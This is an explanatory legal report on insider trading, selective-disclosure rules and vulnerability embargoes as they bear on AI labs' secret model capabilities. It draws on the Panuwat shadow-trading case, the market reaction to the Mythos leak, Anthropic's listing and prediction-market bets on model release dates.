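Matthew Panuwat was head of business development at Medivation, a maker of cancer drugs, and helped it look for a buyer. On 18 August 2016 the chief executive told him and twelve others by email that Pfizer, the preferred bidder, wanted to sign that weekend, and gave the price. Seven minutes later Panuwat began buying call options, which gain value when a share rises, on Incyte, another mid-sized cancer-drug company. He spent $117,000, about half his annual salary. Medivation announced the deal four days after the email, Incyte's shares rose 7.7% that day, and Panuwat made a profit of roughly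 $120,000, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024).

Incyte had no part in the deal, but Medivation's bankers had included it in a list of comparable companies, and analysts had discussed what a sale might mean for similar firms. An economist testifying for the SEC said that a merger usually lifts other shares in the same industry. Panuwat replied that he would probably have made the same trades without the email, citing a Goldman Sachs recommendation that he had not mentioned to investigators.

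Panuwat owed no duty to Incyte, so the SEC had to show that he had breached a duty to Medivation. The judge ruled that the jury could find that duty in any of three sources. The first was Medivation's insider trading policy, which barred employees from using inside information to trade the shares of "another publicly-traded company", including business connections such as major customers, suppliers and competitors. The second was a confidentiality agreement in which Panuwat promised not to use company information for his own benefit. The third was the general duty that employees owe an employer who entrusts them with confidential information, which applies regardless of what the written policy covers.

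In April 2024 the jury took a little more than two hours to find Panuwat liable. The judge later upheld the verdict and imposed the maximum civil penalty, about $321,000, but refused to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC called the case misappropriation "pure and simple", while critics quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* saw an expansion of the law through litigation. One of them, Kayla Kershen, argued that tying liability to company policies would be unfair because the policies vary. Engineers at two AI labs could make the same trade with the same knowledge, and only one might be liable if their labs' policies differed.

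Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and three judges heard the case on 11 June 2026. According to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), they disagreed about the policy's wording. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch" and suggested that the list after "including" was complete, so the policy covered Incyte only if it was one of Medivation's partners, competitors or other listed connections. He also pressed the SEC on whether an employee's general duty could override a narrower written policy. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat. She thought the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing", and that the verdict might stand if there was any evidence that the two companies were competitors, even if one of the jury instructions was wrong.

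Akin's account of the questioning does not mention the third judge, Robert Huie. The firm thought Panuwat could realistically expect a new trial at most. No decision had been reported as of early December 2026. A ruling for the SEC would be the first by a federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory, and it would bind the federal courts in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

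The disputed list would be a poor guide for staff at an AI lab, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software can affect hundreds of listed companies that are not the lab's customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. To prevent staff from trading on that knowledge, a lab would do better to forbid them to use its confidential information to trade any security.

### What the Mythos leak did to share prices

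Anthropic's accidental disclosure of Claude Mythos on 26 March 2026 tested whether a model's abilities are material to other companies. Cybersecurity shares fell the next day. By 15:15 GMT, less than two hours after US markets opened, CrowdStrike was down 5.4% and Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. Tenable, a smaller company that helps customers find weaknesses in their systems, was down 8.3%.

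Reports of the full day's falls differ slightly. Nath (2026), in *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks*, reported falls of about 6% each for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto and 4.5% for a fund of cybersecurity shares. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reported 7% for CrowdStrike and 6% for Palo Alto.

Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto then rose after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April and named both companies among the launch partners. Webull reported that CrowdStrike gained 6.2%, its best day in more than six months, and Palo Alto rose nearly 5%.

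These figures don't separate the effect of Mythos from whatever else moved the market on the same days. But the March fall came within hours of the leak and hit several companies in one industry, and the April rise followed good news for two of them. The information was very probably material to those two companies on Booth's stricter definition, which requires an effect on price. Investors had also reacted to similar news in February, when, as Nath noted, cybersecurity shares fell after Anthropic added a tool to Claude that scans code for flaws.

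Professionals disagreed about which way the shares should have moved. The bank Berenberg thought the abilities were not new in principle. The investment firm Stephens, cited in Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026), expected that models like Mythos might increase threats instead of reducing the need for security products. In April, Ramaswamy's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* recommended buying shares in both companies. Someone who knew everything about the model in March could therefore still have bet the wrong way. That would not be a defence, because a fact can be important to investors even when they disagree about what it implies.

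For most people with early knowledge of Mythos, the easiest trade was in another company's shares. Anthropic had no publicly traded stock in March, as its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Just Broke Cybersecurity's Business Model*, mentioned reported private deals that valued Anthropic at nearly $600 billion, far more than in its February funding round, and a broker's complaint that almost nobody would sell.

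### Who could have traded on Mythos

There is no public evidence that anyone traded on advance knowledge of Mythos. The answers below apply the cases to people who might have had the chance to do so, and a court could disagree with any of these answers.

An Anthropic engineer who bet against CrowdStrike in mid-March would have been in much the same position as Panuwat. The engineer would have learned of the model through work, under a duty of confidence to the employer, and used that knowledge to trade in a company the model affected. Even on a cautious reading of the law, the trade would probably have been illegal, because *O'Hagan* already bars people from trading on secrets entrusted to them. The engineer's best defences would be that the connection to CrowdStrike was too speculative or that Anthropic's policy permitted the trade. The engineer could have asked Anthropic for permission,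 but the company would have had little reason to grant it.

Anthropic's own shares have also traded publicly since November. They sold for $83 in the public offering and first traded at $111.50, according to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026). An employee who sells shares after seeing an unpublished test result that will delay a model falls under the oldest and clearest part of insider trading doctrine, which dates back to the case of Texas Gulf Sulphur's geologists.

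Before the listing, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that Anthropic was considering preset trading plans for all employees, which fix in advance when they sell shares. Other companies usually reserve such plans for executives and some finance and legal staff. *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* (Dong 董), a Chinese article on the same report, adds that Anthropic wanted information to keep flowing freely among its staff after the listing. The more employees know about a dangerous capability, the more could break the law by selling at the wrong moment. A preset plan protects employees only if they adopt it before learning the secret. It is unclear whether Anthropic went ahead.

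An early customer's liability depends mostly on its contract. A company testing Mythos did not owe Anthropic the general duty of loyalty that an employee would. But Proskauer's lawyers think that a fund or company could still be liable if it traded after agreeing to use the information only for the purpose of the agreement. A customer that had agreed to test the model only for defence would therefore take a serious risk by betting against a software maker whose flaws it had found. A customer that had promised nothing would have a stronger case under *Chiarella*. The launch partners' own staff had less freedom to trade. A CrowdStrike employee who knew that Anthropic was about to name the company as a partner, and bought its shares before 7 April, would have been trading on inside information about their own employer.

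An investor in one of Anthropic's funding rounds could generally buy new shares from the company after a private briefing, because Anthropic knew what it had told the investor and could hardly claim that the investor's silence had deceived it. Buying an employee's shares would be riskier if the investor had learned about Mythos in confidence and the employee had not heard. Whether the investor could legally trade shares in cybersecurity companies would again depend on what the investor had promised.

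The courts have not fully settled whether someone who promises to keep information secret also promises not to trade on it. In 2004 Mark Cuban, a large shareholder in the search company Mamma.com, agreed to keep news of a planned share sale confidential. He then sold his whole stake and avoided a loss of about $750,000. A district judge dismissed the SEC's case because Cuban had promised only to keep the secret. An appeals court revived the case without resolving that issue, and in 2013 a jury cleared him. An SEC rule from 2000 treats an agreement to keep information confidential as enough to create a duty not to trade on it. A lab that wants to be sure its investors have this duty should therefore make them agree in writing not to trade on a capability briefing, whether in the lab's own shares or any other company's.

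Outside evaluators usually work under confidentiality agreements, and the Court said in *Dirks* that consultants and other advisers can temporarily take on an insider's duties when a company gives them secrets for its own purposes. An evaluator who bet against a software maker after testing Mythos would probably break the law. An evaluator who told a hospital that the model could get into its systems, and gained nothing by it, would have a good defence to insider trading under the personal benefit test, but the lab could still sue for breach of contract.

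People who discover a capability on their own are much freer to trade on it. In general, a researcher who had made no promises and found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after its public release could trade on the discovery. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude and published the claims, so patients with the devices heard about the problem from people who profited when the shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude sued both firms for defamation.

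Someone who finds a secret by accident may be able to trade on it lawfully. A stranger who came across Anthropic's exposed draft about Mythos before Fortune did, and sold cybersecurity shares, would have had no relationship with Anthropic, and so no duty to breach. The Second Circuit held in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009) that a hacker who gets information by pretending to be somebody else may commit fraud without breaching any duty. Opening an unprotected file involves no such pretence, so the stranger's trade would probably have been lawful.

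Government officials did not have this freedom. Smalera wrote that Anthropic briefed senior US officials and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, before the April announcement, so some of them could have bought CrowdStrike shares before the price rose. The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 confirms that insider trading law applies to members of Congress, their staff and federal employees, and that they owe the government and the public a duty of trust over what they learn in office. Members and senior officials must also report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. An official who traded on a confidential briefing about Mythos would break the law if the information was material and not yet public.

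It is harder to prove that an official traded on inside information. In February 2020 Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and was receiving briefings on the new coronavirus, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million about a week before the market began to collapse. Burr said he had relied only on public news reports. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2021 without charging him, and the SEC closed its own in 2023. An official who traded after an AI briefing could offer a similar explanation, since newspapers had published many warnings about AI and hacking well before Mythos. The duty to report trades would at least make a suspicious trade visible several weeks later.

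In the European Union, most of these people would have fewer defences. The Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 bars anyone who has inside information through their work from trading on it, whether or not they betrayed the source. It also covers anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that they have such information. The information must be precise, unpublished and likely to have a significant effect on prices, but it can relate to a company "directly or indirectly", which makes it easier for the regulation to cover shadow trading. A tester in Paris who sold a European software company's shares after trying an unreleased model could not defend the sale by showing that no contract forbade it. Even the stranger who found Anthropic's draft would have risked liability if the shares had traded on a European exchange.

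### Bets on release dates

Staff at AI companies can also profit from a secret without buying any shares. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on events, including when a lab will release its next model. An employee who knows that a dangerous capability has delayed a release could bet that the model will miss its expected date.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee after its investigation found that the employee had used confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. A spokesperson said that company policy forbids such use. OpenAI has not disclosed what the bets were about.

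Other suspicions rest on trading patterns. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which can point to a likely insider but also to a lucky or well-informed outsider.

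The one criminal case against an employee of a major AI developer concerns search data, not AI capabilities. On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used a confidential internal tool to see the data before Google published it. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket bets and made about $1.2 million. The allegations would have to be proved at trial. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) described the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

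Prosecutors relied on different laws because a bet on search rankings is not a share. To prove wire fraud, they must show that Google's data was property, and a recent ruling has made that harder. In July 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the site featured them on its homepage. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) observes that prosecutors therefore emphasized the search data's value to Google in their complaint against Spagnuolo.

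A lab could probably meet that test more easily than OpenSea, because the abilities and release date of its next model are central to its business and rivals would pay a great deal to know them. The commodities fraud charge can apply even if the information isn't property, but it requires Spagnuolo's bets to count as swaps, a kind of financial contract under the authority of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Sidley's lawyers think that may be hard to establish for bets on search rankings. It could also be hard for a bet on whether a lab will ship a model by Christmas, although the effect of Mythos on cybersecurity shares suggests that such a release can have financial effects well beyond the lab.

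Officials can use these markets too. Prosecutors have charged an Army sergeant, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with insider trading over bets about the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who knew that the government was about to restrict an AI model would have a similar opportunity to bet on inside knowledge.

The preset plans that Anthropic considered for its shares would not stop any of this. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that such a plan has no effect on an employee who uses Kalshi to bet on when a model will come out. Other users can also see these bets while the market is open. If several new accounts suddenly stake large sums against a release date, rivals and attackers may guess, before the lab has told anyone, that something has gone wrong with the model.

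## Selective disclosure to investors before and after a stock listing

Insider trading law mostly restrains the people who trade. It long did little to stop companies from giving important news to a few favoured analysts or funds, because under *Dirks* an insider who passes on a secret breaks the law only if they personally benefit. The SEC closed much of that gap for listed companies with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC document adopting the rule, criticised companies for warning chosen analysts and institutions about their earnings before telling anyone else. The SEC also feared that managers would use information to reward analysts for favourable coverage.

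When a lab discovers a dangerous capability, what it may tell an investment fund, and on what terms, depends first on whether the lab has listed its shares.

### Whom Regulation FD covers

eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* requires a company that gives material nonpublic information about itself or its securities to certain outsiders to give that information to the public as well. The rule covers companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act or must file regular reports with it. Most private companies are outside the rule, but one that sells registered bonds can fall under it. Foreign companies that qualify as "foreign private issuers" are exempt even if they list in New York, though most comply voluntarily.

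The rule applies only to certain company staff. eCFR's *Definitions* cover directors, executive officers, investor relations or public relations officers, and any employee who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. A safety researcher who describes a test result to a fund manager at a conference is usually not speaking for the company in this sense. But if the finance chief sent the researcher to give that briefing, the finance chief is responsible for it. The company does not violate the rule when an employee leaks information in breach of a duty to the company.

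The SEC's first proposal covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. Commenters objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers, strategic partners and regulators. News organisations wanted the press left out. The final rule therefore covers only disclosures to brokers and their analysts, investment advisers and large institutional managers, investment funds (including hedge funds), and shareholders who can be expected to trade on what they hear.

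A listed lab can tell a security agency, a hospital or a newspaper about a dangerous model without triggering Regulation FD. It does not have to publish the information afterwards, even if the agency learns of it long before everyone else.

Strategic investors are harder to classify. A cloud provider that owns part of a lab is a shareholder, but a trade is not foreseeable if the provider has no plans to buy or sell shares and its engineers learn about a model so that they can guard its weights. A cautious lab would still require the provider to sign a confidentiality agreement.

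Regulation FD has another limit, which matters more for AI than for most industries. It covers only information that is about the disclosing company and important to that company's own investors. Suppose Google found that an unreleased model could defeat the only product of a small security firm. If the finding made no difference to Alphabet's value, an Alphabet executive could tell a hedge fund about it without Regulation FD requiring publication, and the fund could bet against the security firm. Insider trading law might still cover the bet as shadow trading, with all the uncertainties of the *Panuwat* case.

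### When and how the company must publish

If the disclosure was intentional, the company must publish the information at the same time. A disclosure is intentional when the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. An executive's unplanned answer to an unexpected question therefore counts as intentional disclosure if it meets this test.

A company that discloses information unintentionally must publish it promptly. The deadline is 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure and realises what it contained, or when the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. A company that discovers the mistake on a Friday evening therefore has until Monday morning.

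The SEC said a company that misjudges whether a fact is material is liable only if no reasonable person would have made the same judgment in the circumstances. This leaves room for error with early test results, which a lab's own staff may not know how to interpret. But the SEC listed "new products or discoveries" among the subjects that companies should review carefully before discussing them. A company cannot split a material fact into harmless-looking pieces and disclose them one at a time, although an analyst may lawfully combine trivial facts into an important conclusion.

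Companies usually make news public by filing a Form 8-K, a short report of current events, or issuing a press release. Labs tend to announce models on their own blogs and on X, which is less certain to count as public disclosure. According to *What's the Deal?*, a practitioners' guide from Free Writings, a website counts only if investors already recognise it as a channel for company news. A post on an executive's personal account probably doesn't count unless the company has told investors in advance to look there.

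Under Regulation FD, a lab that has told one fund too much must then tell everyone the same thing, including attackers. This remedy is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities, and the rule has no exception for facts that are unsafe to publish. The lab's lawyers will therefore want any investor briefing to fall within one of the exceptions the rule does have.

### Secrets told in confidence

The company does not have to publish what it tells people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants, or people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be oral, and Free Writings points out that it need not include a promise not to trade. The SEC expected insider trading law to deal with anyone who misused the information. In the Mamma.com case, Mark Cuban's defence exposed the weakness in that expectation, because he argued that he had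 promised only to keep the information secret, not to refrain from trading.

With confidentiality agreements in place, a listed lab could brief ten large funds on Monday and a security agency on Thursday, and never tell the public, without violating Regulation FD. Many funds would decline the briefing, because a manager who accepts confidential information about a company may be unable to trade its shares for months and has to explain to colleagues why the fund isn't trading while the price moves. The rule discourages private briefings mainly through this inconvenience.

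### How the SEC enforces the rule

The SEC's best-known case under Regulation FD was against AT&T. In March 2016, the company learned that a steep fall in smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts for a third consecutive quarter. According to the complaint, three investor relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms individually and gave them internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and in April AT&T reported revenue that beat the lowered forecasts. AT&T had told its investor relations staff in internal documents that investors generally considered this type of information material.

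In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. AT&T, Inc*, Judge Paul Engelmayer (2022) called the lawsuit "a rare litigated enforcement action" and rejected AT&T's argument that the rule against selective disclosure violated its right to free speech. Cooley PubCo (2022), a blog on corporate disclosure, reported that he found the evidence that AT&T had selectively disclosed material information "formidable", but thought a jury could reasonably disagree about whether the executives knew they were doing this or were reckless in not knowing. He also observed that the SEC had enforced the rule "relatively sparingly" and had signalled that it would not pursue borderline cases.

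AT&T settled that December without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid $6.25 million, which the SEC (2022) described as the largest penalty ever in a Regulation FD case, and the executives paid $25,000 each. AT&T's revenue in 2016 was about $164 billion, so its penalty equaled about twenty minutes of revenue.

A smaller case is closer to an AI lab's position. In June 2017 the drug company TherapeuticsMD met the Food and Drug Administration about a product the agency had declined to approve. The company published nothing about the meeting, but the next day it privately told analysts that it had been "very positive and productive". Its shares rose about 19% the day after that, and in 2019 it paid $200,000 to settle the SEC's charges. By the same reasoning, a listed lab may discuss a dangerous model privately with government testers, but if it then hints to a few analysts that the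 talks went well, it must tell everyone.

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. Under the text reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation FD* (2000), failing to make a disclosure the rule requires does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, so shareholders cannot sue for fraud on that ground. A company that violates the rule also keeps its access to simplified forms for selling new shares. The commissioners kept the penalties mostly mild to avoid frightening companies into silence.

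### What a private lab may tell its investors

A private lab has no duty to treat its investors equally or to publish what it tells them, but the fraud rules still apply when it sells shares. If a prospective investor asks whether safety testing will delay the next model, and the finance chief says no despite having a test result that makes a delay likely, the company may have committed fraud. The finance chief could generally decline to answer, as long as the silence didn't make anything else the company had said misleading.

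Beyond that, the information investors receive depends on what they have negotiated. Start-ups commonly sign an investors' rights agreement, which entitles larger shareholders to financial statements, a budget and some access to management. These agreements commonly let the company withhold trade secrets and refuse information to competitors. A major investor may therefore have a right to the quarterly accounts but not to the results of a dangerous-capability test. The chief executive may still share those results to secure the investor's money. Employees and people who bought a few shares on a private marketplace usually get much less.

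Confidentiality agreements with investors protect a lab's secrets, but the lab decides their terms. Besides restricting what an investor may trade, an agreement can allow the investor to warn a government agency of a danger. The lab has little commercial reason to include that permission, and the investor has little reason to insist on it.

Anthropic was unlisted during all its 2026 funding rounds, and OpenAI still was in early December. OpenAI could therefore show an unreleased model to a chosen investor without publishing anything. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, is listed and therefore subject to Regulation FD. If a Microsoft executive told a fund manager that OpenAI's next model had a dangerous new ability, and the news was material to Microsoft, Microsoft would have to publish it.

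### Anthropic's listing, stage by stage

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026. SEC staff could read and question the draft, including anything it contained about the dangers of Anthropic's models, for almost five months before the public saw a version of it. But these staff review a prospectus to check whether it gives investors enough information. They have no authority to stop a model's release and no particular expertise in the damage a model could do, for example to a power station.

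During those months the company could also sound out large investors. The law generally forbids a company to offer its shares before it has publicly filed a registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. Rule 163B, described in the SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019), makes an exception for "testing the waters", which means discussing a possible offering with large institutions to gauge their interest. Any company may do this before or after filing. Congress had previously allowed it only for companies with annual revenue below about $1 billion.

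A company that uses Rule 163B does not have to file its presentations with the SEC, although SEC staff may ask to see them. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted companies to file the slides once they went ahead with an offering, so that investors could compare them with the prospectus. The SEC did not require this, but it kept the ordinary liability for misleading statements and reminded listed companies that Regulation FD would still apply to them.

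Anthropic was not yet subject to Regulation FD, so that reminder did not concern it. If its executives had described an unreleased model's hacking ability to a pension fund in July, no securities rule would have required them to publish the description or obtain a promise of secrecy. The fund could not yet have bought Anthropic's shares on an exchange, but it could have owned shares in dozens of software and security companies. Anthropic's investor meetings in San Francisco in mid-October, before the public filing, fit the description of testing the waters.

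Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, and from then on anyone could read the same document as the large funds. This was exactly 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which executives and bankers present the company to investors, and 15 days is the minimum the SEC expects. Buyers can sue over a material error or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so anything important that Anthropic had told institutions privately ought to have appeared there. But a prospectus can meet this requirement with a general warning that the company's models could help attackers, so an investor who has watched a demonstration still knows more than one who has only read the prospectus.

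The roadshow began on 10 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders were offering 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, and that the registration had not yet taken effect. During a roadshow, the law closely controls written offers but leaves executives free to talk. Regulation FD does not cover these conversations either. A company going public normally posts a recorded version of its presentation for everyone, but the meetings where fund managers ask questions stay closed. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. These investors bought the same shares on the same day as the institutions but could not question the finance chief in private.

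When trading began on 19 November, the shares rose from the $83 offer price to as much as $114.99, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors who disagree this much about a company's value would pay well for reliable information about its next model.

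Regulation FD began to apply to Anthropic at about the time of the listing. Its exception for a registered offering continues after trading begins, for as long as dealers must give buyers a prospectus, which is generally 25 days for a new listing. Anthropic could therefore discuss the offering privately with investors until about 13 December. The exception would cover a private conversation with a shareholder about a dangerous test result only if the conversation was really part of the offering. Before the listing, the company could have told its largest shareholders about a delay like the one it announced on 30 November before the rest found out.

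Nasdaq goes further than Regulation FD. It expects listed companies to publish material information promptly even if they have told nobody, but lets them wait when they can keep it confidential and publishing it would harm a legitimate corporate aim. For some kinds of news released during trading hours, companies must alert the exchange's surveillance staff at least ten minutes before telling the public.

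### Safety warnings during an offering

A company that promotes its shares before the law allows is doing what lawyers call gun-jumping. The SEC interprets an "offer" broadly, so publicity that generates interest in a company can count as one even if it never mentions shares. A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose, so the strictest limits applied to Anthropic from before 1 June until 26 October. That period included the release of Fable 5, Amazon's discovery of the jailbreak and the government's export controls.

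A company that breaks these limits may have to postpone its offering, and people who bought shares may have up to a year to demand their money back. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public. Google had to reproduce the interview in its prospectus and warn investors that it might have to buy back shares if a court found a violation.

Statements about dangerous capabilities are hard to handle because they are also advertisements. The claim in Anthropic's leaked draft that Mythos was far ahead of its rivals in hacking was a warning to defenders, but it would also have appealed to investors. An SEC safe harbour protects factual business information that a private company regularly publishes for customers and suppliers, and a system card released alongside a model fits that description fairly well. The safe harbour does not cover forecasts,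 so a lab that wanted to warn the public about what its next model would probably be able to do would have less protection. Its lawyers might advise it to wait or to put the warning in the prospectus.

There is little sign that these limits silenced Anthropic. It released Fable 5 eight days after its confidential filing, and Amodei argued about the Mythos timeline on X on 21 October, five days before the prospectus became public. Outsiders cannot know what lawyers removed from drafts. The rules still clearly give a company an incentive to disclose privately, because they restrict only what it says in public. In the same months it may speak privately to large institutions under Rule 163B, and it may brief any government agency, since a warning to officials is not an offer of shares.

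The rules may soon loosen. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported in May that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome reform of the restrictions, which the agency had not updated for more than 20 years. Atkins wanted to encourage more companies to go public, but a clearer rule could also make it easier for a lab to publish a warning during an offering.

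### The European rules

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company with shares on an EU market to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, even if nobody outside the company has heard it. Regulation FD, by contrast, requires publication only if the company has told someone outside.

A company may delay publication on its own responsibility if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Until June 2026 it also had to be satisfied that the delay was unlikely to mislead the public. If the information leaks, the company must publish it as soon as possible. If Anthropic had been listed in Paris when outsiders found its draft about Mythos in March, it could not have issued a milder statement and held the full announcement until April, unless it could show that the news was unlikely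 to affect its share price.

The Listing Act amendments changed these duties from 5 June 2026. In a drawn-out process, such as merger negotiations, a company now has to publish only the final event, but it must still keep the intermediate steps secret. The amendments also replaced the vague condition about misleading the public with a requirement that the delayed information not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same matter.

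It is unclear how the change applies to AI models. If training and testing a model count as one drawn-out process, a lab could treat an alarming test result as an intermediate step and say nothing until it decides whether to release the model. If discovering a dangerous capability counts as a separate event, the lab must publish the discovery or justify a delay. The new condition could rule out a delay if the lab had recently assured investors that its next model was on schedule or posed no unusual risk.

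In the EU, it is illegal to pass inside information to even one person, except in the normal exercise of one's job or duties. The European Court of Justice interpreted this exception narrowly in *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005). An employee representative on a Danish company's board had told his union's chairman about a coming merger, and the chairman told colleagues, one of whom bought shares. The court held that such a disclosure is lawful only if it is strictly necessary for the person's duties, and that the sensitivity of the information counts against sharing it. Even when a company has a proper reason to tell an outsider, it must publish the information at the same time unless the recipient has a duty of confidentiality.

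The European equivalent of testing the waters is the market sounding, in which a company or its bank asks investors whether they would take part in a possible transaction. Before revealing inside information, the company gets the investor's consent to receive it and explains that the investor may not trade on it or pass it on. Rule 163B requires neither step. The company also keeps records for five years and tells the investor when the information stops being secret. The European procedure has been optional since December 2024, but companies that follow it are protected from a charge of unlawful disclosure.

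The duty to publish applies only to companies that have requested or approved trading in their shares on an EU market, so a lab listed only on Nasdaq is exempt. The bans on insider dealing and unlawful disclosure can still apply if its shares also trade on a European venue, as many American shares do in Germany.

### A model that can attack power grids

Suppose the finance chief of a listed lab invites the manager of a fund that owns 2% of the company to a demonstration in which an unreleased model takes over a realistic copy of a power grid's control system. The lab has told neither the electricity companies nor the government. The result is probably material, because it shows that the lab is ahead of its rivals and makes a delay or a government ban more likely.

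| What the lab does | Lab listed on Nasdaq | Lab listed in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the fund manager, with no promise of secrecy | Must publish at the same moment | Has probably made an unlawful disclosure, and must publish |
| Shows the fund manager under a confidentiality agreement | Regulation FD does not require publication | Still needs a professional reason to tell this fund; may delay publication if it meets the conditions |
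| Tells a security agency | Regulation FD does not apply | Generally lawful if the agency must keep the secret |
| Tells a newspaper | Regulation FD does not apply | Must publish at the same time |
| Tells nobody | Regulation FD does not apply; Nasdaq expects publication unless the lab has a good reason to wait | Must publish as soon as possible or meet the conditions for delay |

The confidentiality agreement matters most in the United States, where signing it makes the demonstration lawful. The fund manager then learns about the danger to the grid before any grid operator does. In Paris, the finance chief would also have to explain why the fund needed to see the model. Asking a large investor to finance a year's delay might be a good reason, but wanting to impress a shareholder would be a poor one.

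Both systems handle the danger itself clumsily. The Paris lab would want to delay publication to keep attackers from learning what was possible, but the general test for delay refers to the company's legitimate interests. The regulation lets banks delay to protect the stability of the financial system, but it has no similar provision for the safety of the electricity supply. The lab would have to argue that publishing would harm the lab itself, for instance by exposing it to lawsuits or theft. That should not be hard, but the argument would leave out the people in danger.

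The fund may also own shares in electricity companies. European law would very likely forbid it from selling them after the demonstration. In the United States, whether it could sell would depend on what it had promised and how far the courts treat shadow trading as insider trading.

Neither Regulation FD nor the Market Abuse Regulation would require the lab or the fund to warn the grid operators. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would also bar the fund manager from warning them voluntarily.

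## Embargoes and early access for those who can repair the damage

Grid operators who heard about such a model early could patch their systems and watch for intruders. For decades, computer security researchers have warned the people who can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. They usually do this under an embargo, an agreement that some people will receive information early and keep it secret until a set date or event.

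Under a press embargo, a journalist gets a story in advance and agrees not to publish it before a set time. A vulnerability embargo covers a software flaw and lasts until the maker has a patch or a deadline passes. Restricted model access goes further because it gives recipients a working tool for making their own discoveries. It often has no end date, and the public may know all along that the model exists. If someone steals a tester's login, the lab can cancel it, but the thief will still know about any flaws they have already found.

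### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and release it to users before anyone publishes the details. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may contact all the makers and agree with them on a common disclosure date.

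Researchers and software makers have long argued about who sets that date. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers let the makers decide for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now sets the timetable itself. Most of the deadlines below come from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and Willis (2025) announced the early public notice as a trial.

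| Time | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About a week after the report | Project Zero names the product and the deadline, without details | Companies that build on the product can prepare to pass on the fix |
| 90 days after the report | The maker should have released a patch; if not, the details become public | Attackers often find the same flaws, so delay is dangerous |
| Up to 14 days more | The maker can finish a patch that is nearly ready | Some makers release patches on a fixed monthly date |
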